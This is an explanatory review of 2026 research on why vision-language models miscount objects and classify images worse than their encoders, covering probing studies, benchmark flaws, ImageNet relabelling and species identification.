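Counting had the lowest average of the 21 abilities, at 16.0%. The next lowest, reading the content of text, averaged 31.6%. Before Su and colleagues updated the results for GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed every attempt at 61.8% of the counting questions. Counting has little effect on the overall scores, because about 71% of the questions concern text, charts or shapes. The study included no Claude or Gemini models.

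One counting question shows a picture full of rings and asks how many are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in its three attempts, and the four models that Su and colleagues examined gave answers from 16 to 171. The models' reasoning included counts by coordinates, which looked like measurements but produced inconsistent totals. The question is demanding for one classed as "easy". Counting to 106 within 60 seconds would require counting almost two rings a second, so the reviewers may have used some regularity in the layout.

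The measure in the table is called pass@3. A question counts as solved if at least one of three attempts is correct:

pass@3 = (questions with at least one correct attempt) / (all questions)

Giving credit when any of three attempts is correct makes a model look more reliable than it is. If a tray holds six eggs and a model answers five, six and seven, it gets full credit, although a user who asked once would have had a one-in-three chance of getting the correct answer. GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5% of the counting questions by this measure. Its accuracy per attempt was therefore between 9.2%, if it was right only once on each of those questions, and 27.5%, if it was right all three times.

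Removing questions that models already solved pushes the scores in the other direction, and could have a much larger effect. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 counting questions correctly and the researchers discard 930 of the ones it got right, its score falls from 95% to 29% (20 of 70). HumanSightBench scores are therefore not estimates of how often models miscount in everyday use.

Su and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't report which models they used for the screening, what threshold they set or how many questions they removed. The ranking is uncertain for the same reason. If GPT-5.6 Sol helped select the questions, for example, its low score would partly reflect the removal of questions it could answer. Some models also received shrunken images, while the human reviewers could zoom in on the originals.

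Models score far higher on CountBench, which has no such screening and consists of photographs with two to ten objects. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement of February 2026 lists scores of 97.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 97.2% for the largest Qwen3.5 model, 91.9% for GPT-5.2 and 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Asking a model to count the mugs on an uncluttered shelf is probably closer to CountBench than to HumanSightBench.

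## Why do models give the wrong number?

Suppose a shelf holds twelve mugs and a model answers "ten". Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, divide counting into three steps, any of which could have failed:

1. Telling objects apart. If two overlapping mugs register as one, the count is short from the start.
2. Sensing how many there are. The model has to combine the separate mugs into a quantity, and this quantity may be too rough to distinguish twelve from ten.
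3. Naming the number. The model may have the right quantity and still write the wrong numeral.

Sharper images could help with the first step but not with the third. Three research groups have concluded that the encoder usually works correctly and that the error arises somewhere between the language model's internal vectors and its written answer. Most of their evidence comes from probes and very simple images, so it is less clear whether this holds for crowded photographs.

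### A small model that counts Go stones

Pang and colleagues at ETH Zürich built a model small enough that they could control everything it learned. Its image encoder and language model had two layers each. The images showed Go boards, which have 19 × 19 = 361 positions, and the model had to count the black stones. Each board also had white stones, up to 30 more or fewer than the black ones, so the model couldn't work out the answer from the total area covered by stones. Every stone filled exactly one image patch.

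The language model first learned to count up to 99 characters in text. The whole model then learned to count up to 49 stones in images, while its training on text continued. When it received a board with 75 stones, it had learned to answer "75" to questions about text, but it had never trained on an image with more than 49 stones.

The model counted perfectly up to 49 stones, but its accuracy was 0% from 50 stones on. In text, it counted perfectly up to 99 characters and failed from 100, so it hadn't learned a general rule for counting there either.

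To find out which step failed, Pang and colleagues trained a probe on the encoder's output to decide whether a given position held a black stone. They trained it only on boards with up to 49 black stones. They then added up its decisions over the whole board and called the total the hidden number:

N_H = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

Here zᵢ is the encoder's vector for position i, and f is 1 if the probe detects a black stone there and 0 if it doesn't. If N_G is the true number of black stones and N_P is the model's answer, two differences show where the error arose:

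vision gap = |N_H − N_G|

language gap = |N_H − N_P|

Suppose a board has 75 black stones. If the probe detects all 75 and the model answers 49, the vision gap is 0 and the language gap is 26, so the error arose after the encoder. If the probe detects only 60 and the model answers 60, the vision gap is 15 and the language gap is 0, which would suggest that the error arose in the encoder.

The vision gap stayed at about zero up to 120 stones, while the language gap rose sharply at 50. When the model was wrong, it mostly answered 49 (the largest number it had learned to give for an image), a small number such as 5 or 6, or nothing, rather than numbers scattered around the true one.

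### Comparing quantities without naming them

In another task, the model received an image and a list of characters and had to say whether the board had as many black stones as the list had characters, without having to name the number. Training again used no more than 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, the model was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although it couldn't name any of these quantities. Its accuracy started to decline about halfway through this range and was no better than guessing with 100 or more stones.

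An accuracy of 70% is consistent with only a rough sense of quantity, because telling 75 stones from 95 characters takes much less precision than writing "75". It therefore doesn't establish Pang and colleagues' conclusion that the model has a robust sense of quantity and fails only at naming.

They also looked for the attention heads the model needed for each kind of counting. In 74% of cases, no head was needed for both counting stones and counting characters. They take this as evidence that the model represents numbers in images and numbers in text separately. However, the language part of this model has only four heads. If each task needed one head, chosen at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time.

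### Hiding stones from the language model

To check that the model uses what the probe detects, Pang and colleagues chose one to five black stones that the probe had found and blocked the language model's attention to their tokens. If the answer depends on those tokens, hiding three of 30 stones should change it from 30 to 27. The answer fell by exactly the number of stones hidden in nearly all cases with up to four, and in about three quarters of cases with five.

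This is strong evidence that the model counts with the tokens the probe identified. But all the boards in this test had at most 49 stones, and the model counted those perfectly, so the test doesn't show how the model uses the same kind of token on a board with 75 stones, where it fails.

### The same test on Qwen3-VL-32B

The small model failed on numbers of objects that never appeared in its training images. A large VLM's training data includes many pictures of, say, fifteen objects, so its errors may have other causes. Pang and colleagues therefore repeated the main tests on Qwen3-VL-32B, using boards of 6 × 6 positions with up to 20 black stones. Each stone was 32 by 32 pixels, the area that one of Qwen's visual tokens covers. The other open models they tried couldn't reliably count even fewer than ten of these stones.

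Even with a chain of thought, Qwen's accuracy fell once a board had more than five black stones, and it was close to zero by 15. Its accuracy at counting characters stayed above 50%. Unlike in the small model, the hidden number contained some noise, but it was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The language gap was far larger and grew with the number of stones. Probes could still detect the stones with more than 99% accuracy in the first 40 of the language model's 64 layers, and slightly less accurately after that.

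Qwen's errors suggest that naming is not the only fault. When it miscounted characters, it was usually off by exactly one. When it miscounted stones, its answers spread widely on both sides of the true number, which Pang and colleagues interpret as estimation instead of counting. A wide spread is expected if Qwen had only a rough quantity, but harder to explain if it had the exact number and only named it wrongly.

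### Retraining only the output layer

Alghisi and colleagues searched for the faulty layer in five VLMs, using images of one to nine coloured shapes on a black background. The VLMs were right 46% to 75% of the time, and adding objects usually lowered their accuracy. When the question was about magenta circles, adding red circles of the same size lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 36 percentage points and InternVL3's by 2.

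The last part of a language model is its output layer. It takes the final internal vector, h, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary:

score of token n = wₙ · h

Here wₙ is a list of weights for token n, and the model normally writes the token with the highest score. A linear probe scores the same vector in the same way, but with its own weights and only nine numbers to choose from. For LLaVA-OneVision, the probe gave the right number almost every time, while the output layer's accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower. The other VLMs showed a similar pattern. Alghisi and colleagues conclude that the final vector contains the number and that the output layer's weights are the main source of errors.

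If so, changing only those weights should correct many of the answers. They retrained the output layer of each model, once with drawings and once with 3,000 photographs, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The training drawings showed different combinations of shape and colour from those in the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Drawings: before | Drawings: after | Photographs: before | Photographs: after |
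|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9 | 89.3 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5 | 81.1 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7 | 80.1 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| InternVL3 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 70.5 |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7 | 66.6 | 46.3 | 51.0 |
| Average | 61.0 | 78.1 | 57.8 | 62.2 |

Retraining removed 44% of the errors on drawings but only 11% of those on photographs. Most errors on photographs therefore either arise before the output layer or need more training data to correct. Even on drawings, the retrained models fell well short of the probes' near-perfect scores. One likely reason is that the probes were tested on the same kinds of shape they were trained on, while the retrained output layers were tested on new ones.

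### "The Count Is There, but Misaligned"

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answer with the number that a probe could recover from the same vector. The study used four sets of 1,170 drawings, each with one to nine separate objects on a white background. The sets differ in whether the objects in an image share a colour and whether they share a shape. A fifth set contains CountBench images with up to nine objects. The models were two versions of InternVL2 and two of Qwen3-VL, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

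The researchers trained probes on the last text token's vector in every layer to predict the true number, the number the model would answer, and whether that answer would be wrong. On the drawings, most types of probe recovered the true number with F1 scores (a measure similar to accuracy) above 80%, and they were nearly perfect on Qwen3-VL-8B. The true number became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer did. The type of probe that treated the number as a position on a single scale did poorly, especially in later layers, while the successful types could treat the numbers as separate categories.

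El-Shangiti and colleagues then compared the directions that two probes use to read the vector, one trained on the true number and the other on the model's answer. For the more flexible probes, these directions were almost perpendicular. The researchers infer that a model can represent the right number in one form and produce its answer from another, which is the misalignment in the title. This inference is uncertain because a vector has so many dimensions that two probes can read the same information along different directions. Also, when a model answers most images correctly, the two probes learn from nearly the same labels, so the low alignment may partly reflect how the probes were trained.

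To test for causation, they changed the vector while the model was working:

h′ = h + α · s · d

Here d is a direction of length 1 that points from the probe's weights for the model's answer to its weights for the true number. The factor s is the typical size of the entries in h, and α sets the strength of the push. In InternVL2-1B, the only model tested, the push raised accuracy from 27% to 46% on drawings with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two of the other sets. Random pushes didn't help, and pushing too hard in the right direction lowered accuracy.

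The direction therefore affects the answer. But the researchers needed the true number to choose the direction, and moving the vector towards "seven" might also make the model answer seven when there are five objects. The experiment doesn't show that the vector contained the right number before they changed it.

The researchers' correction method doesn't need the true number. If a probe predicts that the first answer is wrong, the model receives the question again, along with its first answer and a statement that this answer is definitely wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CountBench. For the last column, the researchers repeated the question for as many images as the probe had picked, but chose the images at random.

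| Model | First answer | Repeated when the probe predicts an error | Repeated every time | Repeated at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 40.2 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 46.8 |
| InternVL2-4B | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 72.9 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.9 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 81.1 |

The correction added 4 to 9 points, but repeating every question worked about as well, so the probe's main benefit on these images is avoiding unnecessary repeats. The probe mattered more for InternVL2-1B on drawings, where it raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points on each of the four sets, while repeating every question lowered accuracy on two of them.

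CountBench is also an easy test of whether the method works on real photographs. Peinl, Tischler and colleagues (2026) point out in *SITUATE* that many of its images with larger numbers contain icons or other artificial content, and that images with nine objects often share a layout that a model could recognise without counting.

### Do the probes find a number or only the objects?

Pang and colleagues' probe makes a separate decision about each position, and the researchers add up the results, so the hidden number doesn't have to exist anywhere in the model. A vision gap of zero therefore shows that the encoder distinguishes the stones from one another, which is the first step of counting, but not that the model has combined them into a quantity.

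The probes in the Trento study give a number, but they may be getting it from how many pixels are lit. On a black background, nine circles light up nine times as many pixels as one circle of the same size. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) criticise the study for using such simple images. They say a linear probe can exceed 99% on these images even before the VLM has processed them.

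The same objection applies to *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which probed six VLMs and CLIP with images of up to 100 objects. Fu and colleagues could read the number of objects from early layers of the image encoder, and strong and weak models differed mainly in the later layers of the language model. But the dots in the images for these probes had a fixed size, so the coloured area grew with the number. Fu and colleagues call their evidence correlational.

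Che and colleagues used a more direct test, with pairs of images that had the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. While Qwen2.5-VL-7B processed one image, they replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the other. If the answer changed from three to five, the replaced vectors must have carried the number. Up to about layer 15 of the language model's 28 layers, replacing the vectors for the visual tokens changed the answer. In later layers, this had less effect, while replacing the vector for the prompt's last token had more, with its effect peaking at layer 23.

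They also trained two kinds of probe on each layer. The first predicted whether two visual tokens belonged to the same object, and it improved gradually through the early and middle layers. The second predicted the number of objects from the average of all tokens that covered objects, which largely removes total area as a clue. It performed poorly at first and improved sharply between layers 15 and 23. This suggests that the encoder supplies separate objects and the language model later turns them into a number, so the count can be wrong even when the objects are separated correctly.

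*Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* explains how that could happen. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so each additional object increases the objects' share of the attention by less than the one before. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) derives this for a single attention head. In a simple version, an image has M tokens, n of them contain an object, and each of these attracts r times as much attention as a background token. The share of the attention that goes to objects is then

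A(n) = rn / (rn + M − n)

With 100 tokens and r = 20, the share rises from 17% to 29% when going from one object to two, but only from 66% to 69% when going from nine to ten. The head's output vector changes in proportion to this share, so the vectors for nine and ten are about five times closer together than those for one and two. Qwen3-VL-8B more often named a number correctly when its internal vectors for that number formed a more distinct cluster, with a correlation of 0.78 across ten numbers.

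Che and colleagues found a similar pattern in the vectors for black dots. The vectors for one to four dots formed separate clusters, and those for larger numbers overlapped more and more. If the vectors for nine and ten dots overlap, no output layer can reliably distinguish them.

Fu and colleagues' scores are also consistent with models having a rough sense of quantity. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right number for 84% of their images, but it had only 12 options, and the larger ones were far apart. A model needs only a rough estimate to choose 18 when the nearest options are 11 and 29. The four best VLMs averaged 95% accuracy for 1 to 4 objects, 86% for 5 to 20 and 52% for larger numbers.

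For simple drawings, there is good evidence that the encoder distinguishes the objects and that counting fails at a later stage. There is much weaker evidence that models represent the exact quantity and only fail to output it. Models may sometimes miscount and sometimes fail to output a correct count, since retraining the output layer corrected many answers.

### Crowded photographs

Go boards suit an image encoder unusually well because each stone fills one patch or token and no stone hides another. Objects in photographs are rarely so well separated. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that hidden or camouflaged objects could cause errors that their boards don't capture.

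*GeoScope* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight open VLMs the harder task of counting cars, trucks, ships and storage tanks in aerial photographs. All eight undercounted once a view contained more than a certain number of objects, a limit the paper calls the counting horizon. For most of the models, this limit was about five. In one view with 33 small vehicles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 10.

How far Qwen3-VL-8B could count depended on how large the objects appeared. When Deng and colleagues magnified small views, the model's average count stayed within 21% of the true number for up to 160 objects. In large, unmagnified views, it undercounted however many objects there were. If the only problem were naming the number, magnifying the objects shouldn't help, because the number stays the same. So some of the error probably arises when the encoder has to tell small objects apart. The rest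 may arise later, since a large view also adds background tokens that compete for the language model's attention.

In the largest aerial images, some objects can almost disappear when the image is shrunk for the model. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a car 15 pixels long in a scene 10,000 pixels wide shrinks to two or three pixels. One of Qwen3-VL's visual tokens could then cover dozens of parked cars.

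Some apparent miscounts on photographs come from flaws in the benchmark. Peinl and colleagues found a TallyQA question about motorcycles whose official answer includes one that isn't visible. Qwen3-VL-32B, the model that failed on 15 Go stones, scored 92% on CountBench but 33% on a selection of TallyQA questions with mostly larger numbers, many hidden objects and some ambiguous wording.

### Did the encoder ever learn about number?

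Another explanation, given in *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026), is that training on images and captions teaches an encoder almost nothing about number. If an encoder has to match an image to the caption "three mugs on a shelf" and the other captions describe dogs and beaches, the word "mugs" is enough to identify the right caption, so the encoder gains little from learning what "three" looks like.

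CLIP responds to the names of objects in a caption and tends to ignore the number words, according to findings by Roni Paiss and colleagues cited in *CountFormer* (2025). Peinl and colleagues report that the same group then tried to teach CLIP to count. The original model scored 33% on CountBench, and further training raised its score to 50%. The score reached 76% only after the group strictly filtered the training images and balanced small and large numbers.

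Chapus and colleagues tested 16 VLMs on short videos that showed 5 to 50 cubes or spheres of one colour. No model gave the exact number more than 27.6% of the time. Each model gave certain numbers especially often, and it was most accurate when the true count was one of these and far less accurate at neighbouring counts. An encoder that represents number poorly could cause this pattern, but so could a fault in how the model names the number. The small Go model also gave one answer, 49, especially often, although its encoder kept every stone distinct.

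The Go model helps little in deciding between the explanations. Its encoder never trained on captions, so a lack of number words in captions can't explain why the model failed at 50 or more stones. But the encoder learned to represent stones through training on counting, so its vision gap of zero is weak evidence about encoders that learned from captions. The result for Qwen3-VL-32B is more relevant, because its developers started from a contrastive encoder and a probe could still locate almost every stone.

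The two explanations can both be right. Captions may teach an encoder to represent what is at each position without requiring a total, which leaves the language model to add up the objects. If so, training on counting questions should help. PaliGemma 2 scored highest on the Trento drawings, and its training data included the counting questions in TallyQA. Alghisi and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for its lead, but other developers disclose too little about their training data to check.

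## Are vision-language models worse at classifying images than the encoders inside them?

Image classification means picking, from a fixed list of names, the one that fits an image. It takes no counting and little reasoning, so it tests recognition more directly than most questions do. To classify an image, contrastive image-text models such as CLIP turn it into a vector v and each name c on the list into a vector t_c, usually from a phrase such as "a photo of a toaster", and choose the name whose vector is most similar to the image's:

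answer = the name c with the largest cos(v, t_c)

In 2024, vision-language models were much worse at classifying images than the encoders many of them contain, although one would expect them to do at least as well.

### The gap in 2024

Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, compared ten VLMs with two contrastive models on four standard datasets. ImageNet has photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and animal, and the others cover 102 kinds of flower, 196 kinds of car and 101 assorted categories. CLIP, one of the contrastive models, named 74.8% of the ImageNet photographs correctly. GPT-4, the best of the VLMs, scored 60.6% with the full list of names in its prompt. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses CLIP's encoder, couldn't fit the list in its prompt and named 22.8% correctly without it.

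LLaVA's gap was even wider on flowers and cars. With the lists in its prompt, it scored 10.2% on flowers and 0% on cars, while CLIP scored 76.0% and 77.5%. GPT-4 beat CLIP on flowers, with 79.9%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested possible explanations. Rewording the question changed LLaVA's ImageNet score by only about three points. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score on flowers, but only to 18.1%. Shorter lists of candidate names helped more, yet even with two names to choose from, LLaVA was still 6 points behind CLIP on ImageNet. They also calculated the probability of every name under LLaVA and took the highest, which rules out answers that aren't on the list. This brought its ImageNet score to 47.6% after they corrected for names that get a high probability whatever the image shows.

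LLaVA retained most of the visual information needed to classify images. A probe on the vectors in its last layer identified 77.1% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 85.2% for a classifier trained on CLIP's vectors. LLaVA could also learn to classify images by writing text. Its accuracy rose to 85.7% when Zhang and colleagues trained only its connector to name ImageNet's training images.

The remaining possible explanation was LLaVA's training data, which is public, so the researchers could count how often each class name appears in it. LLaVA correctly named 82.7% of photographs from classes with more than 10,000 mentions, but only 3.0% from classes with fewer than 10. CLIP's accuracy didn't follow these counts, so the rare classes weren't just harder to recognise. The researchers concluded that a VLM needs to train on images paired with a name before it can use that name, even if its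 encoder and language model have each learned the class already.

The training experiment supports this conclusion, but it probably overstates the improvement in recognition. Training on ImageNet also teaches a model which of several correct names the dataset uses. A model that used to answer "dog" may have learned to answer "golden retriever" without getting better at telling breeds apart.

Poor classification also leads to wrong answers to other questions. Zhang and colleagues built a test of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4 generated from Wikipedia pages. Each requires a model to recognise the object in a photograph first, for example to identify a guinea pig before saying where the animal comes from. They kept only questions that GPT-4 could answer when given the object's name. When given the photograph instead, GPT-4 answered 61.2% correctly, so most of its errors probably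 came from failing to identify the object.

### One photograph, three tests

A VLM can write anything, so researchers have to decide how to match its answer to the classes in a dataset. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, a study from the Czech Technical University in Prague, compare the three usual methods. One of their photographs shows how much the choice can matter. ImageNet's label for it is "breakwater". Annotators who relabelled it for the study chose "albatross" and "mountain". GPT-4o answered "seagull", which isn't one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Here is how each method might treat this photograph, with invented options for the multiple-choice test:

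1. **Open answer.** The model names the main object without seeing a list, and writes "seagull". Zhang and colleagues counted an open answer as correct only if it contained the label, so this one would be wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead convert the answer into a vector and take the class name with the nearest vector. For "seagull" that might well be "albatross", which is wrong by the original label and right by the new ones.
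2. **Multiple choice.** The model chooses from four names. If they are "breakwater", "violin", "toaster" and "zebra", only one could belong to a photograph of a coast, and the model scores a point for a name it would never have suggested. If the other three are "pier", "dam" and "seashore", it could easily choose wrongly.
3. **Full list.** The prompt contains all 1,000 names. If the model answers "seagull" anyway, strict scoring counts it as wrong. Kisel and colleagues also tried a more lenient version, which converts answers outside the list to the nearest name on it.

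The model could see exactly the same thing in all three tests and be right in one and wrong in another.

Kisel and colleagues measured the effect of the options on 625 photographs, each from a different class, and scored the answers against the original labels. With three random wrong options, GPT-4o scored 99.6%. It scored 95.9% when the wrong options had names similar to the right one, such as "typewriter keyboard" for "computer keyboard", and 90.7% when they were classes that a strong image classifier tends to confuse with the right one. With the full list, it scored 74.7%. Qwen3-VL's score fell further, from 99.3% with random options to 64.2% with the full list.

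GPT-4o's score of 99.6% is implausibly high. The annotators judged the original label to be wrong in 88 of the 625 photographs, but to get this score GPT-4o must have chosen that label for nearly all of them. None of the annotators' new labels was among the options, so it probably chose the least implausible name. A high score on a test like this shows that a model can eliminate absurd options, which is much easier than recognising the object.

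Answers outside the list matter more for some models than for others. The table shows results, in percentages, for 31,250 photographs scored against the new labels.

| Model | Answers outside the list | Full list, strict | Full list, lenient | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.5 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.9 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
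| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 26.8 | 52.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 |

LLaVA-OneVision ignored the list for more than a quarter of the photographs, and its score varied by 18 points between methods. Both LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL did best without a list, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that a list usually helped. Zhang and colleagues matched open answers strictly, which probably explains much of the difference.

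How photographs are grouped in a request also affects the score. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten photographs per request. When all ten came from the same class, its accuracy measured against the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%, because models tended to give every photograph in such a request the same class name.

### Relabelling ImageNet

ImageNet's labels are also part of the problem. Each photograph has only one label, though many show several objects, and some labels are wrong. Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel all 50 test photographs in each of 625 classes, allowing more than one label per photograph. The study left out most wild animals, which take an expert to identify. The annotators found several of ImageNet's classes in 37.9% of the photographs and none in 4.3%. In total, the original label was not among the new ones for 13.8% of the photographs.

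An answer now counts as correct if it matches any of a photograph's labels. The table compares accuracy under the original and new labels, using whichever test, open or full-list, suited each VLM better. The last column covers the 16,177 photographs with a single new label that agrees with the original.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Undisputed single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1 | 47.9 | 41.5 |
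| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 62.0 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 64.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.7 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 | 86.1 |
| SigLIP 2 (contrastive) | 83.3 | 86.8 | 92.0 |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet's labels) | 90.1 | 90.0 | 96.4 |

The VLMs gained 6 to 11 points, SigLIP 2 gained 3.5, and EVA-02, the best supervised classifier, gained nothing. EVA-02 gained credit on 5.7% of the photographs but lost it on another 5.8%, where its answer matched an original label that the annotators rejected. It had learned from ImageNet's training labels, apparently including some of their mistakes. On photographs whose single new label contradicts the original, EVA-02 was right 26.8% of the time and GPT-4o 38.3%.

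### How much of the gap is an artefact?

Kisel and colleagues conclude that much of the reported weakness of VLMs comes from bad labels and flawed tests. The new labels cut the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 by 44%, from 13.7 points to 7.7. But comparing Qwen3-VL with the SigLIP 2 model in the table, which is the same type as Qwen3-VL's encoder, is a better test of whether VLMs fail to use information their encoders provide. The new labels cut that gap from 14.6 points to 10.2, so about 70% of it remained.

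The best evidence that the gap is real comes from the photographs for which both sets of annotators agreed on a single label. SigLIP 2 was 14 points ahead of Qwen3-VL on these, and label errors can hardly explain that difference. The comparison is still imperfect because SigLIP 2 always chooses a name from the list, while Qwen3-VL's best score came from open answers that software converted to the nearest name, sometimes wrongly. The Qwen team also trained the encoder further, so the one inside Qwen3-VL is no longer identical to SigLIP 2.

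The new labels also have flaws. The annotators saw a model's top 20 predictions for each photograph, which may have influenced them. Any answer counts as correct for photographs with no valid label, which could account for up to 4.3 points of any model's gain. In a second round, annotators reviewed the photographs whose new labels contradicted the original. Where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, they accepted its answer about half the time, either as the only label or as an additional one. GPT-4o's accuracy on all the photographs in this round rose from 34% to 55%, which would add about two points to its overall score. However, the annotators saw GPT-4o's suggestions, and other models' scores would change too.

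*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) also reports a gap when models chose among five options that a contrastive model had picked to be hard to tell apart. Averaged over ImageNet and datasets of flowers, pets and food, Molmo scored 68.4% and its CLIP encoder 86.7%. Qwen2-VL scored 87.9%, 4.6 points below its encoder. So the size of the gap depends heavily on how developers build and train the VLM.

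Ghosh and colleagues started with a simple model that scored 52.8% and improved one part at a time to find out which choices matter. Training the connector on captions raised the score to 57.9%, a newer language model raised it to 63.0%, a better encoder to 68.0%, and training the language model on captions as well to 73.4%. The newer language model helped about as much on general questions about images, but the last two changes helped mainly with classification. Detailed captions written by people worked no better than captions collected from the web. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap with Qwen2-VL to that model having thousands of times more training data. They didn't have the computing power to test this, but it fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation.

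### Species and other fine distinctions

The classes that Kisel and colleagues left out are among the hardest. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open VLMs to identify organisms in 100,000 photographs at several levels, from phylum (such as animals with a backbone and their close relatives) to species. On average, the models named the right phylum 72.5% of the time, the family 38.2%, the genus 24.7% and the full scientific name 12.3%. The phylum figure is inflated because half of the organisms belong to one phylum.

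BioCLIP-2, a contrastive model for biology, gave the right scientific name 54.4% of the time, twice as often as the best VLM. Rayeed and colleagues treat its score as an optimistic upper bound because the model had been trained on the collection the photographs came from and chose from a list of names, while the VLMs had to write the name.

The models gave an organism's correct common name only 3.9% of the time when they had to write it, but 64.5% of the time when they chose from four options. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models have learned names that they can't produce unprompted. This is probably true to some extent, but the gap between the two scores exaggerates it. The wrong options were random members of the same biological class, so for a photograph of an owl they might be a duck, a finch and a heron, and a model could find the answer by elimination. The open question accepted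 only one common name, though many species have several. The models gave the correct scientific name three times as often as the correct common name, which suggests that some of the common names marked wrong were acceptable.

VLMs were not clearly worse than general contrastive models in *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on photographs of 3,442 bird species. GPT-5 named the correct species 10.4% of the time and the correct genus 45.6% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.7% and 52.8%. The largest version of CLIP scored 7.7% for species and a similar model, MetaCLIP, scored 11.8%, even though both could choose from a list of names. BioCLIP, an earlier version of the biology model, scored 17.0%.

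Some bird photographs don't show enough to identify the species, either because it differs from similar species mainly in its call or because its distinguishing feature is hidden or blurred. A model can only guess the species in these photographs, however good its vision and its knowledge of birds. Lawrence and colleagues collected more than 3,000 such photographs and found that models were barely better than chance at separating them from identifiable ones.

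These tests mostly cover open models and proprietary ones from 2024 and 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better at naming species.

### Failing to see a difference and not knowing the name

When a model calls a polecat a weasel, it may have missed the difference between them, or it may have detected the difference without knowing which name goes with which animal. Kisel and colleagues' small test helps distinguish these explanations, using 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets. An expert labelled the photographs and rejected about 30% of the original labels. SigLIP 2 identified 88.7% of the animals and Qwen3-VL 50.9%. For polecats alone, the scores were 67.9% and 3.6%. An encoder of the type inside Qwen3-VL can therefore support most of these distinctions, so much of the failure must arise after the encoder or from changes to it during further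 training. Some VLMs do well on the test, with GPT-4o scoring 84.3% overall, compared with 80.5% for EVA-02.

Another method is to compare a model's answers with those of a probe trained on its visual features. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for several kinds of image. On remote-sensing images, a probe trained on Qwen3-VL's features identified 96.0% correctly, while the model itself scored 71.3% on multiple-choice questions. The features separated the categories, but the model often failed to connect them to the right names. Yu and colleagues think this is because such concepts are rare in the model's training data.

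For aircraft they draw the opposite conclusion, that the visual features are too weak. Qwen2.5-VL scored 94.8% on multiple-choice questions about aircraft, while its probe scored only 62.1%. But the probe had to choose among all the aircraft types in the dataset, which is much harder than choosing from a few options, so these numbers don't show that the features are too weak. The remote sensing result is more convincing because there the probe did better despite having the harder task.

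The connector also causes some loss. Yu and colleagues trained one classifier on the vectors from LLaVA's encoder and another on the same vectors after they had passed through the connector. The second was 3.4 points less accurate on average across five datasets, which is a small loss compared with the gaps between VLMs and contrastive models.

Accuracy also varies between names within a single group. When Yu and colleagues asked LLaVA to confirm or reject the names of bird species, it was right nearly 90% of the time for some species and about 30% for others. After training on equal numbers of examples per species, it did well on all of them, so none was too hard to recognise from images. The names had hardly appeared in LLaVA's image training data, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the differences arose because its language model had been trained on more text about some birds than others.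 This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues tracing LLaVA's uneven ImageNet scores to its image data, because ImageNet includes many common objects that do appear in that data.

The pattern of a model's mistakes can also suggest their cause. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested small VLMs, which named the right species 37% to 44% of the time. Accuracy on mule deer was only 3.1%, and the models tended to confuse them with a closely related deer. Accuracy on aardvarks was 17.1%, and the wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals. Hardly any animals look like aardvarks, so the models had probably seen too few photographs of them labelled with the name. The mule deer errors could have the same cause, or the models may have been unable to tell the two deer apart by sight.

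A VLM may also have learned a category's name and encode the relevant visual features, but fail to connect the two. *Fine-R1* (2026) reports that training a VLM to reason about fine-grained categories made it better at naming them, though its visual features and its knowledge of the categories hardly changed.

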